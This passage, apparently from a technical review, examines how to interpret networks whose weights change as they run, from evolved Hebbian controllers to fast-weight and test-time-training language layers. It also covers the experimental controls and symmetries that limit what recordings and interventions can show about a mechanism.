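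The evidence that this explains the scores is correlational. Weights changed 2.6 times as much per step in networks that did best with a positive η as in networks that did best with a negative one. Among the fifth of networks whose weights changed least, 93% did best with an anti-Hebbian rule, compared with 64% of the fifth whose weights changed most.

A simple example shows why these figures are hard to interpret. A connection has a weight of 0.4 and no decay, and its sending neuron has a constant activity of 1. The receiving neuron has no other input, and its activity equals the weight.

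| η | Weight at start | Weight after 20 updates | Average change per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 0.033 |
| −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.013 |

The Hebbian changes are 2.6 times as large, although the connection and the size of η are the same. (The exact match with the measured ratio is a coincidence, since more updates would give a higher ratio.) So if the researchers measured each network at its own best setting, the rule itself may have caused the difference, which then wouldn't help explain why the network did well with that rule. If they measured all the networks at the same settings, the result is puzzling, because the networks with the largest weight changes should be most at risk of runaway growth, yet they were the most likely to do best with a Hebbian rule.

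Decay also limits growth, and setting λ to 0.01 instead of zero made harm three to eight times less common, which supports the explanation. But in high-mid networks, Hebbian settings were consistently harmful even on the grid with stronger decay. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, for example, a grown weight can't grow without limit, because it shrinks towards at most 0.5 as long as no activity exceeds 1. However, strong decay also erases the grown weights, which could itself be harmful. A better test would limit the size of Hebbian weights without erasing their relative strengths, for example by normalising them, and check whether the anti-Hebbian advantage disappears.

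*Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection* (Tyulmankov, Yang and Abbott, 2022) explains an anti-Hebbian advantage in a different network, one trained by gradient descent to report whether a pattern has appeared before. Training could make the plasticity rate positive or negative, and networks with a negative rate recognised patterns over considerably longer intervals. Each pattern weakens the connections it uses, so the hidden neurons barely respond when it returns. The rule then changes almost nothing, which leaves older memories intact. This explanation depends on how the network stores patterns, so it does not apply to balancing a pole.

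### Random wiring, with the same positive weights

To test whether these results depend on growth, Medvid and colleagues built 11,810 random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the 2,362 grown networks that scored at least 200. They drew the weights uniformly between 0.01 and 1. Only 65 of the random networks (0.56%) scored at least 200, compared with 4.7% of the grown ones.

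Anti-Hebbian settings also worked better in these random networks, with d = 1.79 in the low-mid group and 1.67 in the high-mid group. This is good evidence that the advantage does not require growth. We can't conclude from these figures that the advantage is larger in random networks, because they come from the 75-point grid, while the figures for grown networks come from the 248-point grid.

Medvid and colleagues conclude that the advantage is general to small recurrent networks on this task. But all the networks they compared started with only positive weights. The published rule can make weights negative, which would give these networks inhibition they lacked at the start. For example, if other inputs hold both neurons at an activity of 0.5, and η is −0.05 with no decay, a weight of 0.1 reaches zero after eight updates and then becomes negative. A Hebbian rule would only strengthen this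 connection. The anti-Hebbian advantage might therefore be specific to networks that start without inhibition. Random networks with both positive and negative weights would test this.

Regret in the high-mid group was 40% for random networks and 86% for grown ones. In the near-perfect group, it was 14% and 89%. Medvid and colleagues infer that growth makes networks more diverse in the plasticity they need. However, the random groups contain only 18 and 4 networks. One setting can suit four networks more easily than a hundred, and regret for a single network is zero by definition. Computing regret for equally small samples of grown networks would make the comparison fairer.

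### A mixed result on a second task

The researchers repeated the study on Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing its free end above a line. Of 5,000 grown networks, 513 were good enough to analyse. When each network used its own best settings, 93 to 97% of the networks in each group improved, but no shared setting improved the average network. The best rates were 10 to 100 times smaller than on CartPole.

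Anti-Hebbian settings again did better on average, with d between 0.09 and 0.48, but the best setting was Hebbian for 185 networks and anti-Hebbian for 151. These results are compatible because d covers all the settings tried, including many bad ones, so a positive η can be riskier in general and still be best for a particular network. When evolution set the rate, 18 of 30 runs ended with a negative η, which could easily be due to chance.

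Evolution with plasticity did not outperform evolution without it on either task. When the mass of the arm's lower link doubled partway through the episode, networks with evolved plasticity had slightly lower fitness than those without (0.775 against 0.786), apparently because evolution could find wiring that coped with the change. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* also found no clear effect on pole balancing, where every method reached the maximum, but it found that plasticity improved evolved controllers on the harder tasks of landing a spacecraft, hopping and walking on two legs. The plasticity rules in that paper included reward, so the lack of benefit in the grown networks may be due to their simpler rule or to the tasks.

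### From scores to a mechanism

Testing thousands of networks showed how widely the best setting varies and how often plasticity does harm, which nobody could have learned from one network. But the scores don't show how the weight changes keep the pole up. Two networks could each gain 60 points from plasticity, one because it overreacts less and the other because it responds sooner.

Some controllers of this kind are small enough to analyse fully. When Glybovets and Medvid penalised large networks in their 2025 study, evolution produced controllers with six or seven neurons that could balance the pole. If the activity resets at each reading, such a network retains information from earlier in the episode only in its weights. A researcher could record every weight after plasticity is switched on, then repeat the run while holding one connection constant at a time to see which changes matter.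 The result might not apply to larger networks. Without the penalty, 89 of 100 evolutionary runs produced controllers with 100 neurons, one for every square of the grid.

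## Sequence models that rewrite some of their weights as they read

Like the grown controllers, some language models change part of their weights by a one-line rule. They do this as they read each token (a word or part of a word). The weights that change are called fast weights, and the slow weights control how they change. In all of these models, gradient descent rather than evolution sets the slow weights during training, after which they stay fixed.

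Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe the structure these models share. The slow weights compute a key, a value and a query, each a list of numbers, from each token's input. The key and value determine what the network writes into its fast weights, and the query determines what it reads out. A transformer, the standard design for language models, computes the same three lists but stores every key and value separately in a cache that grows with the text, whereas a table of fast weights stays the same size.

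### Storing values under keys

The simplest rule adds the product of the value v and the key k to the table W. The network then reads W with the query q:

W ← W + v kᵀ

o = W q

Each entry of v kᵀ is one number from the value times one number from the key, so this is a Hebbian rule. If W starts at zero, after t tokens it is v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ. Multiplying this sum by q gives

o = (k₁ · q) v₁ + (k₂ · q) v₂ + … + (kₜ · q) vₜ

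Each k · q is a single number that is large when the key and the query match. The output is therefore the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. This is linear attention. (Ordinary attention, also called softmax attention, first converts the matches into positive weights that add up to 1.)

Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (1, 0), and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. A query equal to the first key should return the first value, (1, 0), but it returns (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.6) because the keys overlap. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable in a longer text.

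The delta rule reduces this interference by reading what W already returns for the new key and storing only the difference:

W ← W + β (v − W k) kᵀ

The rate β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1, W returns (0.6, 0) for the second key before the second write, so the rule stores (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1) under that key. The simulated bees evolved the same kind of correction, with nectar in place of the value.

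| Query | Correct value | Additive rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| Second key | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |

The newest pair is now exact, but the older one is slightly worse than under the additive rule. If the two tokens kept alternating, the errors would shrink toward zero, because each write corrects one pair's error and leaves the other pair with an error 60% as large.

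The delta rule helps most when a key reappears with a new value. The additive rule then retrieves the sum of the old and new values, whereas the delta rule with β = 1 retrieves only the new one. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) simulated this using keys of 128 numbers with varying amounts of random noise, and scored how much more closely the retrieved value resembled the new value than the old one. The score stayed at about zero under the additive rule. Under the delta rule, it was 0.999 without noise, 0.74 when noise reduced the typical similarity of the two keys to about 0.76, and 0.13 when their similarity was about 0.16. A model can therefore replace an old value only if it produces nearly the same key again.

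Later designs also weaken what the table already stores. Gated DeltaNet multiplies all of W by a number between 0 and 1 before each correction (*KDA+*, 2026). *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) introduces separate controls for erasing and writing.

### Weight changes as steps of gradient descent

A test-time training (TTT) layer treats its fast weights as a small model that it trains while reading. For each token or group of tokens, it computes an inner loss, usually a measure of how badly the small model predicts the value from the key, and takes a step of gradient descent:

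W ← W − η · (gradient of the inner loss)

Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) derive both earlier rules this way in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*. If the inner loss is half the squared distance between W k and v, its gradient is (W k − v) kᵀ, and the step is the delta rule. If the inner loss is −v · (W k), which falls as the prediction lines up with the value, the gradient is −v kᵀ, and the step is the additive rule.

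Gradient descent therefore operates at two levels, much as evolution and plasticity do in evolved networks. The inner loop changes the fast weights while the model reads. The outer loop runs only during training and adjusts the slow weights and the starting fast weights to improve the whole model's predictions. It favors a low inner-loop loss only when that helps those predictions.

Yu Sun and colleagues introduced TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP in 2024. In 2025, Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues introduced LaCT, which updates its weights in large chunks to make better use of the hardware. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops the key-value loss and trains part of the model on its errors in predicting the next token. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains each layer of the memory separately, and *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and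 colleagues, 2026) lets all the layers of a language model share one memory.

| Design | Where the fast weights are | How they change |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP | A single table, or a two-layer network | A step on a squared error, using groups of 16 tokens |
| LaCT | A small network with three tables | A step on a dot-product loss, using hundreds or thousands of tokens |
| TTT-E2E (Tandon and colleagues) | Part of the last quarter of the model's blocks | A step on the next-token error, using about 1,000 tokens |
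| DeltaTTT | A two-layer network | A separate delta rule for each layer, at every token |
| Universal TTT | Small networks shared by all layers | One combined step for every 4,096 tokens |

### Probing and tracking the weights

If the fast weights form a single table, a researcher can multiply it by any key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the result is a vector of the same kind as the stored values. Repeating this with the same key after every token would show how one stored value builds up, fades or changes, without following thousands of separate weights. Miconi and Kay did something similar when they froze their network and showed it single items. However, the resulting vector is in the layer's internal code, so a researcher has to follow its effect on later layers to find out what it means.

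The size of each update is also easy to record, but its meaning depends on the rule. Under the delta rule, the update is proportional to the error v − W k, so a small update can mean that W already held almost the right value for k. Under the additive rule, the update's size depends only on the current key and value, so we can't use it to infer what W already holds.

In *LongVU-TTT*, Ahmed, Abdulah and colleagues (2026) use weight updates to find important moments in videos. Their measure combines how sharply the gradient changes direction between frames with how much the inner loss rises, and it helps choose 128 frames from up to 512. They found that the fast weights helped less the further back the relevant evidence was, and concluded that the weights combine information over time but do not reliably store individual events. A large update can therefore mark a change in the video without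 leaving a lasting record of it.

### Swapping the weights between texts

Several recent language models are hybrids that combine fast weights with some layers of ordinary attention. In Qwen3.5, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters) and Falcon-H1-3B (3 billion), whose recurrent state follows a related rule. They let each model read a context, erased either its attention cache or its recurrent state, and then asked it a question.

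With only the attention cache, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a dictionary or list, but their accuracy was zero with only the recurrent state. But when the context told the models which language to answer in, they kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state. With only the cache, they almost never used the right language, though they could still name it when asked.

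Erasing one memory creates a combination of memories that never occurs in normal use, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also gave the model the cache from one context and the recurrent state from another, much as Masse and colleagues shuffled memories between trials. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first context, in the language requested in the second.

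After reading a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often identified "sleep" as a word on the list when it wasn't. They rarely made this mistake with unrelated words. The state seems to preserve a list's general subject better than its individual words.

The fast weights still play a part in looking things up. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key. At the last token, they replaced the output of a block of three fast-weight layers with its output from a prompt about a different key. In 99 of 100 cases, the model gave the value of the other prompt's key. The same replacement in any other block had no effect. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer, so the fast weights help to determine which entry the next attention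 layer looks up.

Removing the same block left accuracy at 100%, because later layers made up for the loss. But in the next attention layer, attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the block's role.

### Do the updates memorise key-value pairs?

According to the usual account, the inner loop memorises key-value pairs so that a query can retrieve them later. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes this as a regression problem, in which the layer must find a function that maps each past key approximately to its value. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual account in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They studied LaCT models for language and for drawing a scene from new viewpoints, and ViTTT, a related image classifier.

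They changed the models in three ways. First, they reversed the inner gradient and trained new models from scratch, so every update increased the inner loss. Second, they read the fast weights with the key instead of the query. Third, they simplified the layer step by step until only linear attention remained. Higher is better for every measure except perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

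| Version | Language (perplexity) | New viewpoints (decibels) | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Inner gradient reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

None of the changes made much difference. Liu and colleagues also took more inner steps per update in trained models. This usually lowered the inner loss, but the models performed worse on their tasks.

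Their explanation starts from the last layer of the small network that holds the fast weights. This layer has a table of weights W and receives the activity φ(x) for an input x. By the chain rule, a gradient step changes W by the product of φ(k) and a vector g, which is the change in output that would reduce the inner loss, scaled by the learning rate. After many tokens, W is its starting value plus the sum of these products. Multiplying W by φ(q) therefore gives the formula for linear attention, with φ(k) as the key and g as the value. The proof requires the last layer to be linear with no constant term, so it covers a broad class of TTT layers but not TTT-E2E.

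This algebra is compatible with the layers having memory, since linear attention also stores values under keys. In the two-token example, it returns them with some interference. When the inner loss is a squared error, g contains the difference between the value and the current prediction, so the formula allows error correction. The proof shows the form of the computation, but not whether a trained model uses it to retrieve particular items.

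### Why a reversed gradient can still store a memory

Hu's reply concerns the reversed gradient. With a dot-product loss and a linear memory, reversing the gradient stores −v under each key instead of v. In the two-token example, the first key then returns (−1, −0.6). If training also reverses the sign of the slow weights that read this output, the model gets (1, 0.6), as before. Hu proves that the same holds for small networks with a linear last layer, if the starting weights of that layer also change sign. We would therefore expect the result with the reversed gradient whether or not the layer is a memory. Liu and colleagues also explain the result by a sign change that the slow weights compensate for, but they still count it as evidence against memorisation.

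With a squared error, reversing the gradient has a different effect, because each step then increases the error. Hu trained a small eight-class classifier both ways. It still learned with the reversed gradient, but reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 79.5% with the normal one.

The other findings are also weaker evidence against memory than they seem. A dot-product loss rewards large outputs as well as accurate ones. In a linear memory, taking three steps instead of one triples what the layer writes, which lowers the loss without making the stored value more accurate. The slow weights were also trained to read a memory written in one step, so extra steps could make a genuine memory harder to read.

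Using the key as the query still retrieves values that the model has stored under similar keys. Tandon and colleagues made a related change, in which the model reads with the key, using the weights from before the update. The loss of their 760-million-parameter model rose by only 0.001. These results show that a separate query is mostly unnecessary for predicting text. A test that requires the model to recall a particular item would be more informative about retrieval.

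Li and colleagues ran such tests on language models with about 0.5 billion parameters, hiding an item in a long text and asking for it later. The models' ordinary attention reached back only 512 tokens per layer, so all 24 layers together could pass information along only about 12,000 tokens. In the easiest test, with texts of 32,000 tokens, one version of LaCT still found the item 88.8% of the time, so its fast weights must have carried some specific information. It succeeded only about 2% of the time in the two harder tests, so this memory was unreliable.

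This version computed every gradient at the starting weights, so each update ignored what the model had already stored. It averaged 37.87% across all three tests, compared with 28.25% for the standard version, whose updates take earlier ones into account. That is weak evidence against error correction, because the whole advantage came from the easiest test (90.9% against 44.9%). The standard version did better on the other two (28.1% against 15.8%, and 11.8% against 7.0%). DeltaTTT, which corrects errors in each layer separately, averaged 50.47%.

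### Interventions on finished models

Hu also intervened on trained TTT-Linear models without retraining them. The models read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace* in stretches of 2,048 tokens, starting each with fresh fast weights.

| Intervention | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Current prediction left out of the error | 13.15 | 11.68 |
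| Fast weights frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Inner gradient reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

Reversing the gradient ruined these models, although Liu and colleagues had found it harmless when models were retrained with it. Training can evidently find slow weights that work with either direction, but a finished model depends on the direction it was trained with. Neither retraining nor Miconi's controls, which also used new networks, could have shown this dependence.

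Freezing the weights more than quadrupled perplexity, so the models depend heavily on their updates. But that would be true of any kind of memory, because a frozen layer can't carry information from one token to the next. Leaving out the prediction is a more specific test of the delta rule, which differs from the additive rule by subtracting that prediction. Leaving it out raised perplexity by only about 3%, even when Hu rescaled the remaining updates to their usual size.

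The small effect doesn't settle how much error correction matters. The models normalise their predictions before comparing them with the value, so the remaining part of the update still depends on the current weights. The test also used only one book, which may have been in the training data, and did not require the models to replace an old fact with a new one.

Liu and colleagues are most convincing when they argue that much of the machinery in these layers adds little. Their best language model changed only the last layer of its small network and reached a perplexity of 15.93, compared with 16.43 for the original. *Modular TTT* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested which components gave consistent gains, and the best resulting design only matched Gated DeltaNet at 410 million and 1.45 billion parameters.

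### How much interpretability work exists

Only a handful of studies have tried to interpret TTT layers, mostly in 2026 and mostly on small models. Liu and colleagues used models with 760, 114 and 90 million parameters, and Hu's largest had 1.3 billion. Cai and colleagues stopped layers from reading what other layers had written to the shared memory in models with 124 and 760 million parameters, and performance fell. Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, but they compared performance and speed and did not try to explain what the weights store. Liu and colleagues expect their proof to cover Titans, another well-known design, but have not tested this. Interpretability work on the simpler gated delta rule has covered larger models, including the models of up to 27 billion parameters that Zeng and colleagues studied.

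### What the known equation explains

Knowing the update equation makes some questions much easier to answer than in evolved networks. In linear attention, all connections in a table are equally plastic, unlike in Miconi and Kay's network, and each token contributes exactly (k · q) v to the output. With the delta rule, later tokens also erase part of what earlier ones stored, but their keys determine exactly how much.

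In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) predicted the effect of individual writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B by multiplying three numbers: the share of the write that has survived forgetting, the match between its key and the current query, and the match between its value and the output weights for a particular word. For example, if forgetting removes 1% per token, about 0.61 of a write is left after 50 tokens. If the key match is 0.5 and the value match is 2, the write raises the word's score by about 0.61. Across eight typical patterns of writing, the median R² between predicted and measured effects was 0.98.

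Young obtained these patterns by training a second network to describe the state as a sum of a few simple writes. Each table in the model has 16,384 entries, but a single write needs only 256 numbers, 128 for the key and 128 for the value. At 92.4% of the positions tested, replacing a real write with the best-matching pattern disturbed the model's output less than deleting the write did. But the patterns may not be the units the model itself uses. When Young retrained the second network from a different random start, fewer than 1% of them reappeared, and in Qwen3.5-4B the replacements worked no better than chance.

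The equation doesn't explain why the slow weights produce the keys, values and queries they do, and it describes only one layer at a time. A change in one layer's fast weights alters its output, which changes the keys and values that later layers compute. With a nonlinear memory, even a single layer is harder to follow, because each update can change how the layer responds to later keys. When a model reads "Answer only in French", we can calculate exactly what each word adds to each table, but we can't yet explain why those additions make the model answer in French.

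## What recordings and interventions can prove about a mechanism

Knowing the update equation does not by itself explain a fast-weight layer, and analyses of the other networks stop short in other places.

| Case | Recorded | Intervened on | Rebuilt | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bees | The two colour weights | Learning rate, flowers | The learning rule, as equations | A high learning rate makes the bees avoid variable flowers |
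| Memory-task learner | Activity | Nothing in the finished network | Nothing | Inherited weights combine the two stimuli before any learning |
| Fixed-weight food circuits | Activity and its equilibrium points | Inputs, held constant | A finite state machine | The circuits learn by moving between basins of attraction |
| Short-term memory networks | Activity and synaptic values | Both, shuffled between trials | Nothing | Some networks rely on their synapses alone for a brief memory |
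| Walking robots | Weights | Weight updates, body | Nothing | Some gaits need the weights to keep changing, others don't |
| Order learner | Activity, plastic weights, modulatory signal | Items and pairs shown | A program without neurons | An error also moves absent items that the network has linked to those shown |
| Grown controllers | Scores, sizes of weight changes | Plasticity, physics | Nothing | Weight changes made after the physics changed improved control |
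| Sequence models | Fast weights, outputs | Stored states, updates | The effects of single writes | In some hybrids, the recurrent state sets the answer's language and the attention cache supplies the item |

Recording more of a network does not necessarily support a stronger claim about it. Recording two weights in the bees was enough to support a claim about causes, but recording every neuron of the memory-task learner supports only a claim about what information is present.

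### Many sets of coefficients, one behaviour

An analyst might hope to read a mechanism from the inherited coefficients, but many different sets of coefficients produce the same behaviour. In Miconi's evolved network, the effective weights are W + Π ⊙ P(t), and each reward signal R changes the plastic weights by

P ← P + η · R · E

where E is the eligibility trace. Suppose that someone multiplies every coefficient in Π by a number c and divides the rate η by c. With the same inputs and the same random disturbances, the two versions behave identically:

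1. P starts at zero, so the effective weights equal W in both versions. The activity, the traces and the first reward are therefore the same.
2. The first reward changes P by 1/c times as much in the new version.
3. The coefficients are c times as large, which cancels this difference, so the effective weights are equal again.
4. The same argument applies to every later reward.

For example, the connection described near the start had a fixed weight of 0.2, a coefficient of 0.5 and a rate of 0.1, and one reward raised its effective weight to 0.24. If the coefficient were 5 and the rate 0.01, the same reward would raise the plastic weight by only 0.008, but the effective weight would still be 0.2 + 5 × 0.008 = 0.24.

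Miconi's evolved coefficients reached 1.83 but could just as well have reached 18.3, so the size of a coefficient means little by itself. The ratio between two connections' coefficients and the product of a coefficient and the rate are both meaningful.

The equivalence fails if the rule limits the plastic weights, for instance by clipping them at 1, because the two versions then reach the limit at different effective weights. They may also evolve differently, because a mutation of 0.1 changes a coefficient of 0.5 by a fifth but a coefficient of 5 by only a fiftieth.

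Other changes leave behaviour the same because neurons have no natural order or sign. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the output of a layer of hidden neurons is a sum of their contributions, so their order doesn't affect it. Sixty neurons with no fixed role as input or output can be numbered in about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) also covers sign flips and rescalings.

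These results concern fixed weights. A plastic network has to meet a further condition, because its weight changes must match as well as its weights. For a Hebbian rule that multiplies the activities of the two neurons, the conditions work out as follows:

| Change | Weights | Plasticity coefficients | Works if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the neurons | Rows and columns of every table move together | Move with the weights | The neurons have no fixed role |
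| Flip one neuron's sign | Its incoming and outgoing weights change sign | Unchanged | The activation function is symmetric, like tanh |
| Double one neuron's activity | Incoming weights double, outgoing weights halve | Outgoing coefficients fall to a quarter | Doubling a neuron's input doubles its activity |

(A connection from a neuron to itself keeps its weight in the second and third rows, and in the third its coefficient also falls to a quarter.)

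The quarter arises because the outgoing weights are half as large and should change by half as much, but the doubled activity doubles the Hebbian product. If the whole network shares one coefficient, this change is impossible, so plasticity can rule out a rescaling that an ordinary network allows. Under the ABCD rule, sign flips also require some of the constants B, C and D to change sign, which is possible only if each connection has its own constants.

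Averaging the coefficient tables of several evolved networks is meaningless unless you first match their neurons. It also makes no sense to say that the results of two runs conflict because neuron 12 is highly plastic in one and almost fixed in the other.

By contrast, *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* proves that, under weak conditions, two continuous-time recurrent networks with fixed weights, the same activation function and the same input-output behaviour must have the same number of neurons and the same weights, apart from sign flips and the numbering of the neurons. The rescaling of Π and η shows that behaviour doesn't determine plasticity coefficients in this way. Even where the theorem applies, someone who knows the weights still has to explain what the network computes with them.

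### Three routes from one disturbance

In a plastic network, activity changes the weights, the weights change later activity, and behaviour changes the next input. A disturbance can therefore affect later behaviour directly through activity, by changing the weights, or by moving the body and so changing what the network senses.

In a simple example, one connection starts with a weight of 0.5, and its sending neuron has a constant activity of 1. The receiving neuron's activity equals the weight times the sending activity, and a Hebbian rule with a rate of 0.1 changes the weight after every step. An experimenter then doubles the sending activity for a single step.

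| Receiving neuron's activity | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed, with weights forced to follow the undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the disturbance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One step later | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Eleven steps later | 1.43 | 1.82 | 1.43 |

The effect at the first step passes through activity. Later effects pass through the weight, and they grow because the stronger connection strengthens itself further. Forcing the weight to follow its recorded path removes these later effects but leaves the immediate one.

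Recorded inputs can block the third route in the same way. If the network receives sensor readings from an undisturbed run, its movements no longer affect what it senses. But a robot that stumbles during the test will still receive readings from a run in which it never stumbled, so it can't use them to correct itself as it normally would. The result therefore describes the robot's network, not its ability to walk.

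### What freezing changes all at once

Freezing a robot's weights stops the updates altogether, which also removes their content (how much each connection changes) and their timing (how the changes line up with the stride). If the robot falls over, any of these three losses could be the reason.

Suppose a leg's forward push equals a weight multiplied by a sensor reading, and the weight and the reading rise and fall together between −1 and 1 with each stride.

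| Weight | Average push |
|---|---|
| Oscillates in step with the sensor | 0.5 |
| Frozen at any value | 0 |
| Same oscillation, a quarter of a stride late | 0 |
| Same oscillation, half a stride late | −0.5 |

Freezing the weight shows only that this leg needs a changing weight. The delayed versions show that the changes also have to come at the right moment. With a delay of half a stride, the weight goes through exactly the same values, but the leg pushes backwards.

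To separate these possibilities, a researcher can record the weights throughout a run, switch off the plasticity rule, and impose an altered copy of the recorded history:

| Control | Keeps | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in a new situation | Size, place and order of the changes | Their response to what is happening now |
| Delayed replay | Size, place and order | Their match with the stride |
| Updates shuffled in time | Every single update and their sum | Their order |
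| Updates shuffled between connections | Timing and typical size | Which connection changes |
| History swapped in from another lifetime | A history the rule really produced | Its link to this lifetime's experience |

In a deterministic simulation, replaying the recorded weight changes under exactly the same conditions has to reproduce the original run, so it only checks that the software works. Replay is more informative when another condition changes, such as the slope of the ground. If the robot still walks on a different slope, its weights have to change but don't have to react to the slope.

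Shuffling can also push weights to values the network never reaches by itself, and a failure might be due to those values. Swapping whole histories avoids most of this problem if both lifetimes started from the same weights. Masse and colleagues swapped stored states at a single moment, as did the studies of hybrid language models. None of the robot studies reports replaying a history of weight changes.

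An experiment on a language model with fixed weights shows how much the choice of control can matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting their activity to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This showed that the model depended on the 12 neurons being active, but not that they held information about the question. Replacing their activity with values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing, and the values hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried anything specific to the question.

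Freezing the weights is like zeroing in this respect. Swapping the history is like the replacement, because the weights still update normally and only the content of the updates changes.

### Removing plasticity before or after evolution

Removing plasticity before evolution tests whether networks can evolve to do the task without it, while removing it afterwards tests whether a particular evolved network relies on it. A network may rely on plasticity even if other networks can evolve to do the task without it.

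The simulated running robot with averaged activity and slow updates hardly needed its weight changes once it was running, but evolution without them produced far worse results. The opposite was true of the test-time training layers, where the direction of the inner gradient was essential to models that were already trained but made little difference to retrained ones.

Miconi removed plasticity only before evolution, so the finding that plasticity was necessary applies to networks of this kind under this evolutionary procedure. It doesn't show how much the finished network relies on its plastic weights.

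There is also more than one way to remove plasticity afterwards. Setting Π to zero from birth leaves a network with only its inherited weights, so it never learns, while freezing its weights late in life keeps what it has learned. A network that fails the first test but passes the second has to learn but can then stop. The first test alone can't distinguish this network from one whose weights must keep changing throughout its life.

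### Several explanations that all pass

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. Removing certain single transistors stopped one game but not the other two. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might have concluded that the transistors whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* existed to run that game, although each performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game.

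Jonas and Kording's chip had a known design that the methods failed to recover. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the opposite problem, in which the usual criteria accept too many explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to examine exhaustively, and they did this in two ways:

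- **Circuit first.** They tested every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.
- **Algorithm first.** They listed 56 ways to build XOR from simpler gates, chose two, and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

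Together these make more than 45,000 explanations of activity that amounts to at most nine numbers, and most of the explanations contradict one another. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

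The task accounts for part of this. XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, which suggests that richer behaviour rules some of them out. Using a larger network doesn't seem to solve the problem, though. In one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

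*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that large models can contain several circuits that share few connections but reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some of them must give nearly the same output.

Different circuits can, however, implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits all copied a word from earlier in a sequence, and the task varied only in how rare the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but those for rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

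A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and removed components to confirm that the rules used different parts of the model. Their method detected this difference, so their main result is good evidence that the search for a circuit had picked arbitrarily among equivalent connections.

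*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable in a functional test. Two circuits that look different may or may not do the same thing, so they have to be compared by what they do.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare mechanisms without first describing them. They alter the parts of a model that don't affect its behaviour, which gives many variants with the same mechanism. If a second model's internal activity resembles these variants as closely as the variants resemble the original, the two models probably share a mechanism. To check the method, they built six solutions to one task by hand, four that sort a list and two that count, and made 100 models of each. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 between different sorting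 solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

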